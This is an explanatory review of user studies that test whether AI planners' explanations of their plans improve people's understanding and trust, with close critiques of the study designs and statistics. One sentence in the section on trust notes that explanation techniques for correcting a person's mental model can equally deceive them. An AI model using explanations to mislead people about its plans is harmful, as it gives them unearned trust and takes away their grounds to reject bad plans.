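# User studies on whether plan explanations improve human understanding and trust

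## Planners, plan explanations and how experiments test them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing in advance which actions to take, and in what order, to get from the present situation to a desired one. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) lists electricity grids, air traffic control, mining and underwater robotics among the uses of planning. Plans can run to hundreds of steps, and the people who must approve or follow them often cannot see why a given step is there. Researchers have therefore written software that explains its own plans, and they commonly justify it by saying that explanations help people to understand a planner and to trust it when it deserves trust. Testing whether explanations have these effects requires experiments with people.

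*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes parents who hope to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. The planning task consists of the starting situation (where everyone is at two o'clock), the available actions (drive, shop, cook), the goals, and limits such as closing times. A planner is a program that computes a course of action from such a task. A plan is the sequence of actions it returns, such as driving to the shop, buying food, collecting the children and driving to the match. A plan is optimal if no other plan reaches the goals at lower cost, where cost might be minutes in the car. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it replaces the fixed sequence when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the family might take the main road if traffic is moving and the back road if it is not.

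*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) formalizes planning with a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function that maps a state and an action to the next state and a cost. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ leads from the initial state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. A policy maps each state in S to an action in A.

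Several kinds of program can act as the planner. Symbolic planners search a formal description of the task, probabilistic planners also account for the chances of different outcomes, and reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial, error and reward. Large language models can now plan too. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models and symbolic planners 360 new tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best symbolic planner solved 234. This makes the view that language models cannot plan reliably, still common in papers on explanation, out of date. Language models do not guarantee that a plan is valid, let alone optimal, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate program. Such a program can establish that a plan achieves the goals as written, but somebody has to look at the plan and understand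 it to tell whether the parents wrote down the goals they really had.

### Kinds of explanation

A plan explanation is information given to a person, beyond the plan itself, about why the plan is as it is or why the planner did not choose another. The main kinds differ in what the person is assumed not to know.

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the person lacks a fact that the planner has. If the bridge on the short road closed this morning and the parents have not heard, the planner's longer route looks to them like a mistake. A model-difference explanation supplies the missing fact. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, study a robot inside a damaged building whose commander is outside with an out-of-date map. They define the explanation as a set of changes to the person's model of the task after which the robot's plan is optimal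 in that model too. Listing every difference between the two models would always work, but a minimally complete explanation lists the fewest changes that suffice. It would include the bridge closure but not the library's new opening hours.

The parents may instead know all the facts but have expected a different plan, such as shopping after the match when the planner sends them beforehand. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, report a wide consensus in philosophy and psychology that why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected. The foil determines what counts as an answer. "Because he was hot" may explain why Mr Jones opened a window, but it does not answer someone who wondered why he did not turn on the air conditioning, since the heat is a reason for doing either.

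A contrastive explanation answers such a question, usually by comparing the plan with an alternative. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) proposes forcing the person's preferred action into the plan, replanning the rest and showing both results. The parents might learn that shopping after the match adds forty minutes of driving, or that the shop will have closed.

Getting the foil right is hard because a plan can meet the user's literal request without serving its purpose. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, give a warehouse example in which a robot called Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and the user asks why Tom does not pick it up. Forcing that action into the plan raises its duration from 20.003 to 23.504, so the original was better. But in the alternative plan Tom lifts the pallet and puts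 it straight back down, and another robot delivers it later. Cashmore and colleagues concede that this would not satisfy the user, who wanted a plan in which Tom picked up the pallet for some purpose. Borgo and colleagues had a similar problem in an example with two delivery trucks. Their user wanted to keep one truck in reserve and so asked for a parcel to go on the other. The planner swapped the two parcels, and both trucks still went out.

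The parents may also have goals that no plan can achieve together. If the match and the cooking both fall in the evening, they have to give one up. A goal-conflict explanation names the conflicting goals. Fouilhé and colleagues define such a conflict as a minimal unsolvable subset, meaning a set of goals that no plan satisfies, although any smaller selection from it is achievable. Here the set contains cooking and the match, but not shopping, because giving up the shopping would not help. A parent who asks how to find time to cook learns that they would have to give up the match.

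With three goals, most people would see this for themselves. It would be harder in the parcel-delivery example from *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020), where two trucks have three units of fuel each and the user has eleven wishes for the plan. These wishes produce ten minimal conflicts. One is obvious, since the same parcel cannot go to both the post office and the packing station, but another involves four wishes, any three of which are compatible.

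Explaining a policy is a different problem from explaining a plan, because a policy has no single sequence of steps. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a method that simulates the policy forward from the current state and reports the likely results alongside those of the policy the user had in mind. In the parents' example, it might report that leaving at three usually gets the children to the match on time, while leaving at half past three usually does not. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less direct method, in which a program fits a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour and a language model turns information from the tree into prose. The reader therefore learns about the tree, which may be an imperfect copy of the policy.

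### The argument for explaining plans

Borgo and colleagues begin with the usual justification for explanations, that people can trust an AI system only if they understand what it is trying to achieve and why. The full argument has four premises.

1. People grasp what the explanation says.
2. Grasping it improves their understanding of the planning task, or of the agent that acts in it.
3. Better understanding makes their trust follow the planner's actual reliability.
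4. People whose trust follows reliability accept good plans and reject bad ones.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesise a very similar chain, in which good and satisfying explanations give a person a good mental model, or working picture of how the system decides, and this mental model leads to appropriate trust and good performance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) presents this chain as the model behind the explainable AI programme that did much to revive the subject, run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency.

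Explanations should aim for appropriate trust, or trust calibration, which means that a person's trust or reliance matches how often the planner is right. An explanation that raises trust in a bad plan does harm, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) accordingly counts justified mistrust as a good outcome. Planning researchers often write simply of building trust, and Fox and colleagues list the need for trust first among their reasons for explainable AI. Cashmore and colleagues argue that explanations matter most to the people who must answer for authorising an expensive or risky plan, and such people need grounds for refusing as much as for agreeing. Another reason for caution is that the techniques for correcting a person's mental model work equally well for deceiving them, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*.

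The argument can fail at any step. A parent may understand that the bridge is shut without realizing that dinner and the match exclude each other. Parents who do understand the conflict may still trust a planner whose traffic data are a week old. Even someone with well-founded doubts may accept a plan because checking it would take all afternoon. Since one premise can hold while the next fails, the following sections test them separately. Researchers also cannot skip the intermediate steps by asking people whether they liked the explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, based on an experiment with a chess-teaching assistant, that most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are any good.

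### Where the demand for user studies came from

Researchers were already studying explanation in the 1980s, in expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice from stored rules. According to the history in Chakraborti and colleagues' 2018 paper, those explanations, and the early ones in planning, served mainly to help expert users debug the program. These users can judge an explanation by whether it exposes the bug. A developer building a planner for rescue commanders or parents has no such easy check, because the audience lacks the developer's knowledge.

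Miller and colleagues made this complaint in 2017. They borrowed their subtitle from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers who design for themselves. They argued that AI researchers were likewise building explanations for themselves, relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good one. As evidence, they reviewed the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI. Of 17 papers on the topic, four evaluated their methods with data from human behaviour, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Miller and colleagues called this a light scan and did not claim it was representative. They also allowed that not every paper needs a human experiment, particularly when a method is at an early stage.

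One of the ten untested papers introduced model reconciliation to planning. The next year, several of the same researchers wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had evaluated these algorithms with people, and that their applicability to human-robot interaction therefore "remains suspect" (Chakraborti and colleagues, 2018). They then ran two experiments in a mock search-and-rescue setting, which were among the earliest user studies of plan explanations.

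Testing is still the exception in explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database, found 18,254 papers on the subject and identified 128 with a human evaluation, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher. They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so a paper that described its experiment in other words counted as untested, and they left out workshop papers altogether. As they remark, though, an error of a factor of ten would still leave the figure at 7%. (They also report that none of the papers in Miller and colleagues' scan had tested anything on people, which the scan's own table contradicts.)

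### How the experiments work

In the simplest experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group sees plans with explanations, and the control group does the same task without them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to attribute to chance is evidence that the explanations caused it. The choice of comparison determines what the experiment can show. Eifler and Hoffmann compared their planning tool with and without its explanations, which gives evidence about whether explanations help. Fouilhé and colleagues compared explanations in conversation with explanations from fixed templates, which gives evidence about whether conversation adds anything.

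In a between-subject design, each participant sees only one condition. In a within-subject design, every participant goes through all the conditions, so researchers can compare each person's results across conditions and differences in ability matter less. However, what participants learn in one condition can carry over to the next. For example, someone who learns from an explanation that a bridge is shut will still know it in the round without explanations. Researchers therefore have to vary the order of the conditions or change the tasks between rounds.

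Most studies test explanations on a proxy task instead of in real use. Eifler and Hoffmann wanted to know whether explanations help people find plans that suit their preferences, but participants recruited online have no preferences about imaginary parcels. So they assigned points to each wish and had participants aim for a high total. They acknowledged that this contradicts their starting assumption that users' preferences are hard to express as numbers.

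Researchers use both subjective and objective measures. A subjective measure is a participant's own rating of their understanding, trust or satisfaction, usually on a five- or seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For example, Chakraborti and colleagues asked participants to rate the statement "I trust the robot to work on its own." An objective measure is a score of performance that does not depend on the participant's opinion. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list several, including predicting an agent's next action, picking out its goal from a list, and the score that a person and an agent achieve together. They argue that subjective ratings alone show users' opinions of explanations but not whether the explanations are effective in practice.

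Objective measures also have weaknesses. Gyevnar and Towers note that a participant may guess the next action without understanding anything, and that a team can complete a task without any explanation. If the explanation contains the answer to the test question, a correct answer shows only that the participant read the explanation.

The results often include a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A larger p does not show that explanations are useless, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

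A standardised effect size expresses how big a difference is. The most common, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A large effect can still fail to reach statistical significance, as happened when Hoffman and colleagues checked their satisfaction questionnaire by having eight volunteers rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a very large d of 1.5, but p was just under 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

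For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a person rejects a bad plan, researchers often report odds. Suppose 30 of 40 people who see explanations reject the plan, compared with 20 of 40 who don't see them. The odds of rejection are 30 to 10, or 3, with explanations and 20 to 20, or 1, without them, so the odds ratio is 3. The proportion of people who reject the plan, however, is only 1.5 times as high with explanations, at 75% compared with 50%.

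## Whether people grasp what a plan explanation says

People grasp an explanation when they draw the conclusion it supports. Suppose the planner sends the parents by the long road and adds that the bridge on the short road is shut. Parents who grasp this conclude that the long road is now quicker. A parent who can repeat that the bridge is shut but still complains about the detour has read the explanation without grasping it. Grasp is the least that an explanation has to achieve. It is separate from task understanding, such as knowing which goals exclude one another, and from having a mental model good enough to predict which road the planner would choose tomorrow.

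Outside planning, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an objective test of how well people understand an AI model that makes predictions about applicants from six features. Participants first explored explanations of the model's output, then answered five questions about each of two new applicants, so they had to rely on what they had learned. They rated how easy the explanations were to understand only after answering these questions. The planning experiments that most plausibly tested understanding are older and come from the search-and-rescue work of Chakraborti and colleagues.

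### Explaining a robot's route

Both search-and-rescue experiments used the same 12 maps. The human partner's map was outdated and showed rubble in different places from the robot's map, so a route that was best on the robot's map could look wasteful or impossible on the human's.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested plan-only explanations alongside minimal ones and full ones, which list every map difference. A plan-only explanation lists only the differences that affect actions in the route, so it shows that the robot can carry out the route but not that the route is the best available.

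Suppose a robot's partner expects it to take the west corridor, which is shorter but has collapsed. The robot instead takes the east corridor, which the partner believes is blocked. The plan-only explanation is that the east corridor is clear. The partner then knows the route will work but still has reason to prefer the west corridor. The minimal explanation adds that the west corridor has collapsed, which removes that reason. The full explanation also includes a fallen wall that is on neither route. The minimal and full explanations are both "complete" in the paper's terms, because either one is enough to prove the route optimal.

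In the first experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a route on it next to their teammate's faulty map, and they marked changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal. The researchers dropped five people who had misread the instructions, leaving 22 participants, mostly students, who each explained 12 routes. Ten of the 22 were also told to use as little information as they thought necessary.

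Most explanations from the unrestricted group were full ones that included irrelevant differences, while most from the group told to be brief were minimal. Plan-only explanations were rare in both groups. The researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being told to, and they report that this prediction failed. They suggest that full explanations took participants little effort because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit. People can evidently work out which differences matter, but in this setting most limited their explanations to those differences only when asked to be brief.

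The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people naturally explain plans through model differences. The researchers showed participants how to annotate a map and asked them to do the same, so the differences participants marked partly reflect the instructions. The researchers did this deliberately to find out which differences people would select, and they left room for other remarks, which many participants used. More participants agreed that map changes were necessary for explaining their routes than agreed that map changes were sufficient. Some added cost comparisons or argued against a particular alternative that the teammate might have in mind. Others left out changes that the teammate could infer afterwards, such as a corridor being open when the robot had already driven down it.

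### Judging a robot's route

A second experiment tested whether people understood explanations, rather than how they produced them. In it, 27 participants played the human commander outside. For each map, the robot proposed a route, and the commander had to say whether it was optimal or only satisfactory, meaning that it would work but was not the best. Commanders could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, and they could also pass.

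A right judgement earned 50 points and a wrong one cost 20. Asking for an explanation cost 5, and passing cost nothing. If p is a player's chance of judging correctly without an explanation and q the chance with one, the expected scores are:

- without asking: 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20
- after asking: 50q − 20(1 − q) − 5 = 70q − 25

Asking is therefore worthwhile only if 70(q − p) is greater than 5, which means the explanation must raise the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. A player who was 80% sure would need to expect to be more than 87% sure afterwards.

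Two other rules made asking for an explanation more attractive. The researchers paid a cash bonus in bands, with the top bonus of $10 for a score of 540 or more. A player who asked every time and always judged correctly would score 12 × 45 = 540 and earn $10, while a player who never asked and made one mistake would score 530 and earn $7. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving a route that the robot could not carry out. There were no such routes, but the players did not know that. A player who suspected that even one route in fifty was impossible would expect to lose an average of 8 points by approving a route unchecked, which is more than the points deducted for an explanation.

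In practice, players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map. When it was not optimal, and in theory they should have wanted an explanation, they still didn't ask about 40% of the time. (These rates are rough. The 2018 version of the paper reports 447 routes, although 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.) Players also seemed to split into two groups, one of which asked far more readily than the other. The researchers attribute both departures from the theory to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye, and the needless requests partly to scoring that encouraged caution. Model reconciliation assumes that people notice when a plan is worse than the best one in their own model, but these players often could not be sure.

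The large majority of players who asked judged correctly, but this alone is weak evidence that they understood the explanations, because the right answer was nearly always "optimal". It was "satisfactory" only after a plan-only explanation, and then on only five of the 12 maps (the paper also gives the number as four). If the three kinds of explanation (full, minimal and plan-only) came up equally often, a player who asked, ignored the reply and always answered "optimal" would have been right about 86% of the time.

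Chakraborti and colleagues also make a narrower, better-supported claim, that participants "can differentiate between complete and non-complete explanations". On those five maps the robot's optimal route was the same whichever explanation a player received, but the right answer changed with the explanation. A player who always answered "optimal" would be wrong after a plan-only explanation, and one who ignored the explanation and judged by the old map would be wrong after a full or minimal one, since the route did not look optimal on that map. The researchers report that participants generally chose correctly in both situations, which neither shortcut would produce. Grasping the explanation here means adding the changes to the map and comparing the routes again, which would lead to the correct answer in both. The evidence is limited, however, because with 27 players, five maps and three kinds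 of explanation, there can have been only about 45 critical judgements, and fewer after excluding players who did not ask.

The experiment cannot show how much the explanations helped, because every player could ask for one and the researchers report accuracy only for those who did. Players who asked for an explanation may be more careful than those who didn't, and might have judged better even without one.

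The experiment also does not show that explanations help people tell good plans from bad ones. Every route would have worked, so nobody had the chance to reject an impossible one. On some maps the robot proposed a poor route, chosen to match the commander's outdated map, and a commander who asked for an explanation received an empty one. In the 2018 version, these routes had an average true cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's optimal routes (the averages come from different sets of maps, so the comparison is loose). The commander had no way to discover that a lower-cost route existed.

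The same problem affects the reported rise in trust. A majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, and seeing a dozen workable routes might have raised trust just as much on its own.

Later accounts of these experiments sometimes go beyond the data. Sreedharan and colleagues write that most participants correctly identified the "validity and optimality" of the plans, but none of the plans were invalid, so the experiment could not test whether participants recognized validity. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites the work as evidence that model reconciliation is "a natural and effective approach". The evidence for "natural" comes from participants who were instructed to annotate maps, and the evidence for "effective" comes from an experiment without a control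 group.

### Pictures and text

People can fail to understand a true explanation because of how it is presented. Planning software often prints model differences in a formal notation that means little to beginners. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) compared a text presentation with a visual one. In the visual version, animated icons moved between locations, and coloured markings showed which conditions of an action were missing or wrong.

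Participants in any experiment on model-difference explanations must first hold a false belief. To create one, Kumar and colleagues gave 200 people recruited online a delivery task with two cities, two trucks, two aeroplanes and one package, and planted an error in the description. Half read a version without the rule that aeroplanes can fly only between hubs, and the other half read the wrong starting location for the package. Everyone then had to build a plan that worked under the false description, and the researchers took success as a sign that the person had absorbed it. After they removed people who failed this stage or the attention checks, 170 remained.

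These participants learned that their information contained errors and received the explanation, 87 in the visual display and 83 as text. They answered seven questions about the explanation and then tried to correct their plans, this time without the button that had let them test a plan for mistakes.

| Outcome | Visual display | Text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.022 |
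| Participants who corrected their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% | 0.30 |

The difference in comprehension is statistically significant but modest, at about two thirds of a question. The form of presentation accounts for around 4% of the variation in scores, based on the effect size Kumar and colleagues report. The difference in corrected plans could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of text to about 22 in favour of the visual display. The researchers expect that the result would be significant in a larger study if the proportions stayed the same, but almost any difference would be significant in a large enough study. A study would need over 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this one. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that successful participants took an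 average of 203 seconds to correct their plans with the display and 251 with text, a difference that was not significant either.

The visual display included the textual explanation, so the experiment compared text with text plus pictures, rather than with pictures alone. Participants in the visual group had also used the graphical interface to build their first plan, so that they would be familiar with it. They may have scored higher because they had learned the delivery task better from the pictures before seeing any explanation. Every participant received an explanation, so the study did not measure how many of the seven questions a person could have answered without one.

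Eleven participants answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but still failed to correct their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips in entering the plan and conclude that the questions measure understanding more accurately than the corrections do. Slips are possible, but a person may also know that aeroplanes fly only between hubs and still be unable to work out a delivery that obeys the rule, since the correction requires planning as well as understanding the rule. Good evidence supports the visual display only for helping people answer questions about the explanation.

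### What people ask about plans

The participants in all these experiments received whatever explanation the researchers had built, but people may find an explanation easier to grasp if it answers a question they had. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) collected such questions from 15 people with no background in planning. The participants watched three animated plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They rewatched each video and wrote down questions until they could think of no more, which took 44 minutes and produced 11 questions on average.

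Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". Krarup and colleagues classify 151 (89.9%) as contrastive questions about the plan. For the second and third videos, they told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours "why". But that restriction didn't apply to the first video, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were still why-questions. The preference for "why" therefore looks real, at least for people watching short animations of simple tasks.

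The figure for contrastive questions depends heavily on the coding. When a participant asked why an action was in the plan and mentioned no alternative, the researchers filled in "rather than not being used". Under this rule, almost any why-question counts as contrastive. They describe "Why did the pink square change to green?" as contrastive and exclude it only because it concerns the animation. According to the preprint, one participant asked "Why am I still expecting the AI to make a human logical decision?", which also counted as contrastive. The coding follows the view from philosophy that all why-questions contain a hidden contrast, so the result is not independent evidence for that view.

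Participants named a specific action they had expected instead in only 35 questions, about a fifth of the total. In the largest group, 75 questions, they just asked why an action was in the plan. A planner can respond by forbidding that action and planning again, but the new plan may not answer the question if the person asking had a particular alternative in mind.

A fixed menu of questions can also leave out what people want to know. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) tested contrastive explanations of schedules for household appliances. Some participants tried to ask why the washer ran at one time rather than another. The system could express this only by adding a requirement for the suggested time, which often added an unwanted extra task. Another participant wanted to know why the appliances ran on two consecutive days, which concerns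 a pattern in the schedule rather than a single action. Some questions went unanswered because the planner ran out of computing time.

### What people say when they explain plans

In 2021, Krarup and colleagues built software that answered a contrastive question by showing two plans side by side with the differences highlighted. Participants who tried it wanted a deeper explanation of why the plans differed. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people to write explanations themselves, to find out what a deeper explanation might contain. Each person answered two questions about each of four tasks, for a total of 160 explanations.

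One of the tasks was to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The drive from the depot to the grocer takes 10 minutes, from the grocer to the butcher 15, and from the depot to the butcher 20. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and drive for 25 minutes in total, but an unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first, which takes 35. Participants had to explain why using the unrefrigerated truck takes longer.

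The study analysed the answers using abstractions, which remove a detail from the planning task so that every old plan still works and others may become possible. If the two plans cost the same once the detail is gone, the detail was a cause of the difference. Removing the rule about spoilage lets the unrefrigerated truck take the 25-minute route, so spoilage is a cause.

They score an abstraction on two scales. Convergence is the share of the original difference in cost that disappears:

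convergence = 1 − (difference after the abstraction ÷ difference before it)

Perturbation measures how far the abstraction changes the cost of the original plan:

perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ the original plan's cost

If only driving time counts, removing the spoilage rule gives a convergence of 1 − 0/10 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/25 = 0. Making all driving instantaneous would also give the two plans equal driving times, for a convergence of 1, but it would reduce the original plan's driving time from 25 to 0, for a perturbation of 25/25 = 1. "It takes longer because driving takes time" is a worse explanation than "it takes longer because the meat would spoil", and its higher perturbation reflects this.

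Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed, for example by saying that one involved more steps. The researchers could match 151 explanations (94%) to at least one abstraction, but matches were easy to get, because they counted an abstraction whenever a participant cited a property of the task as the reason, and it is hard to explain a plan without citing one. The prompts also began with "Explain why", which encouraged participants to give causes. The quality of the abstractions is more informative. Of the 265 they extracted, 159 removed the whole difference between the plans, and 127 of those left the cost of the original plan unchanged.

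Another 48 were irrelevant, meaning they did not reduce the difference. More than half of these came from a single question about a satellite with two cameras. Participants, who had the task description and both plans in front of them, blamed the delay on switching on and calibrating the second camera, but the satellite could do this during other tasks, so it added no delay. A planner that imitated human explanations too closely would reproduce such mistakes.

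Krarup and colleagues had also expected each explanation to rest on a single abstraction, but only 71 of the 151 did. The rest combined between two and five. Similarly, in the first search-and-rescue experiment, people listed more than they needed until they were instructed to be brief. Researchers like the shortest sufficient explanation because a program can define and compute it, but neither study clearly showed that people produce it unprompted. These results don't settle whether it is the easiest kind to grasp, since people may write long explanations but prefer to read short ones.

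The 2026 study does not settle that question, because it recorded what people write and did not test what they understand when they read. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, a companion paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, describes a program that uses the study's findings to search for abstractions with high convergence and low perturbation. The best version found its first suitable abstraction in 218 seconds on average, compared with 323 seconds for a search without that guidance. The evaluation measured computing time and the number of abstractions found, but no participants read the results.

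## Whether explanations improve understanding of the planning task

Understanding a planning task means knowing what it allows, including which goals exclude one another. A parent who hears that the match rules out cooking dinner, and stops trying to fit both in, has understood one explanation. If they also understand the task, they should be able to answer questions that no explanation has covered, such as whether the shopping still fits on an evening with the match.

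In the main studies of goal-conflict explanations, participants looked for the best plan they could find, and researchers treated better plans as a sign of better understanding. Researchers could test understanding directly by listing combinations of goals and asking participants which ones are achievable.

### Inferring understanding from plans

Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate the method with the family's three goals, making the match worth 3 points, cooking dinner 2 and shopping 1. As before, the match and the cooking exclude each other, and the person has to find the achievable set of goals worth the most points.

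All three goals would be worth 6 points. A person who does not know that the match and the cooking conflict might try all three first, learn that no plan exists, and give up the shopping because it is worth least. There is still no plan for the remaining two. A person who knows about the conflict can see that either the match or the cooking has to be dropped. Dropping the match leaves 3 points and dropping the cooking leaves 4, so the best achievable set is the match and the shopping.

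Someone could also reach 4 points by trial and error, since three goals allow only eight combinations. Trial and error is harder in larger tasks. One task described below has 12 optional goals, which allow 4,096 combinations, and participants typically tried between 6 and 12 plans.

The goal-conflict studies all used versions of a web tool that Eifler and Hoffmann introduced in 2020. Participants tick some goals, and the planner either returns a plan that achieves them or reports that there is none. Participants with access to explanations can then ask questions before ticking a new selection. The planner has no information about how many points each goal is worth, so participants have to find the best combination themselves.

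Suppose the current plan satisfies a set of goals T, and the participant asks why it does not also satisfy goal p. The answer lists every set C of goals in T for which C and p together form a minimal conflict. To add p, the participant has to give up at least one goal from each set on the list. In the family's case, if the current plan covers shopping and cooking and a parent asks about the match, the list has one set, which contains only cooking. If the list is empty, the tool replies that the goal can be added without giving up any others. Later versions also explain why no plan satisfies a selection of goals, by showing the minimal conflicts within it.

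### Two small trials

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried the tool on six planning researchers from their own group, using the parcel-delivery task with eleven wishes. Only three could ask questions. Everyone had up to ten attempts, and the maximum score was 14 points.

The three researchers with explanations all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 attempts. The three without them averaged 7.3 points after 8.3 attempts. One of these three gave up after five attempts with a low score, and Eifler and Hoffmann left that person out. The exclusion raised the average without explanations to 8.5 points and ten attempts, which narrowed the gap in points but widened the gap in attempts. Eifler and Hoffmann warned that the numbers should be interpreted with care and that the sample did not suit a statistical analysis. A comparison of three experts who already knew the explanation method with two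 others cannot show whether the method helps anyone else.

The trial was more useful for improving the tool. Almost everyone began by ticking a combination of goals that was impossible to achieve. The first version could answer questions only about existing plans, so most participants complained that they could not ask why their selection had failed.

*Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021) next tested lay people, recruited online, on three planning tasks. For each task, 20 people could ask questions and 20 could not. In Transport, two trucks with limited fuel deliver parcels. In Parent's Afternoon, a parent drives relatives to activities and does the shopping before places close. In Rovers, a Mars rover with limited power and storage collects samples and images and has to send the data home during certain periods.

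The group with explanations had the clearest advantage in Parent's Afternoon. Its advantage appeared after about 12 minutes in Transport and disappeared after about 21 minutes in Rovers. The researchers plotted confidence intervals for these scores but reported no significance tests.

Within the explanation group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.33 in the three tasks. None of the correlations, each based on 20 people, was statistically significant. Even a significant correlation would not show that the answers helped, because people who make more effort probably ask more questions and find better plans.

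The researchers asked participants who received no explanations what they would have liked to ask. Seven wanted to know which goals conflicted, which suggests that goal-conflict explanations meet a real demand. Thirteen had questions about the basic rules, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for another truck to collect. Knowing these rules is an elementary part of understanding the task, and a list of conflicting goals does not explain them.

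### The 2022 study

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported on the same three tasks with 100 people per task, half of whom received explanations. This is the main evidence that plan explanations improve task understanding, but it probably doesn't independently confirm the 2021 results. Both papers use the same tasks and quote the same remarks from participants, so the larger study seems to include the smaller one's data.

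Participants received £5 and a bonus of up to £2.50 that grew with the score of their best plan. According to the 2021 paper, the bonus was £1.50 for reaching 60% of the maximum score, £2.00 for 80% and £2.50 for 100%. Many people in that study stopped once they had reached 60%. A person's score therefore depends on how long they thought it worth continuing, as well as on what they understood.

The researchers designed the tasks to be hard to figure out but manageable in under an hour. Conflicts between two goals are easy to spot and remember, so they aimed for conflicts among three or more. In Parent's Afternoon, for example, a music lesson rules out shopping before sports, but the largest conflict involves six goals.

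The table shows the number of minimal conflicts in each task and the p-values for the difference in average score after 9, 18 and 30 minutes.

| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | 9 min | 18 min | 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The explanation group had the higher average score throughout all three tasks. In Parent's Afternoon, the difference was statistically significant the whole time. In Transport, the groups made similar progress at first, and the difference became significant from about 15 minutes. In Rovers, it was never significant, and people without explanations had nearly caught up by the end. Eifler and colleagues plot the average scores but do not state an effect size, so the p-values are a better guide to where the groups probably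 differed than to how much the difference mattered.

In 2021, the researchers suggested that Parent's Afternoon was the most familiar task, but that the results differed mainly because of difficulty. They thought Transport was somewhat too easy, since people could do quite well without help, and Rovers was somewhat too hard even with it. The number of conflicts supports this only for Rovers. Eifler's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, lists all 35 conflicts in Parent's Afternoon. The figure of 25 looks like a slip, because the published breakdown by size also adds up to 35. Parent's Afternoon and Transport therefore had almost the same number of conflicts, so something else must explain why the explanations helped from the start in one and only later in the other.

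The explanation group may have done better in Transport because they spent more time on it. Eifler reports that participants with and without explanations spent similar amounts of time on the other two tasks, but that in Transport more of the explanation group stayed for up to 15 minutes. Their advantage became significant at about the same point. Explanations may have kept people going by giving them something new to try, which would be a benefit, but a different one from better understanding.

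The three results are also less independent than they look. About three quarters of the participants worked on at least two of the tasks and half worked on all three, always in the same group. If more capable people happened to be in the explanation group, they would have raised its scores in every task.

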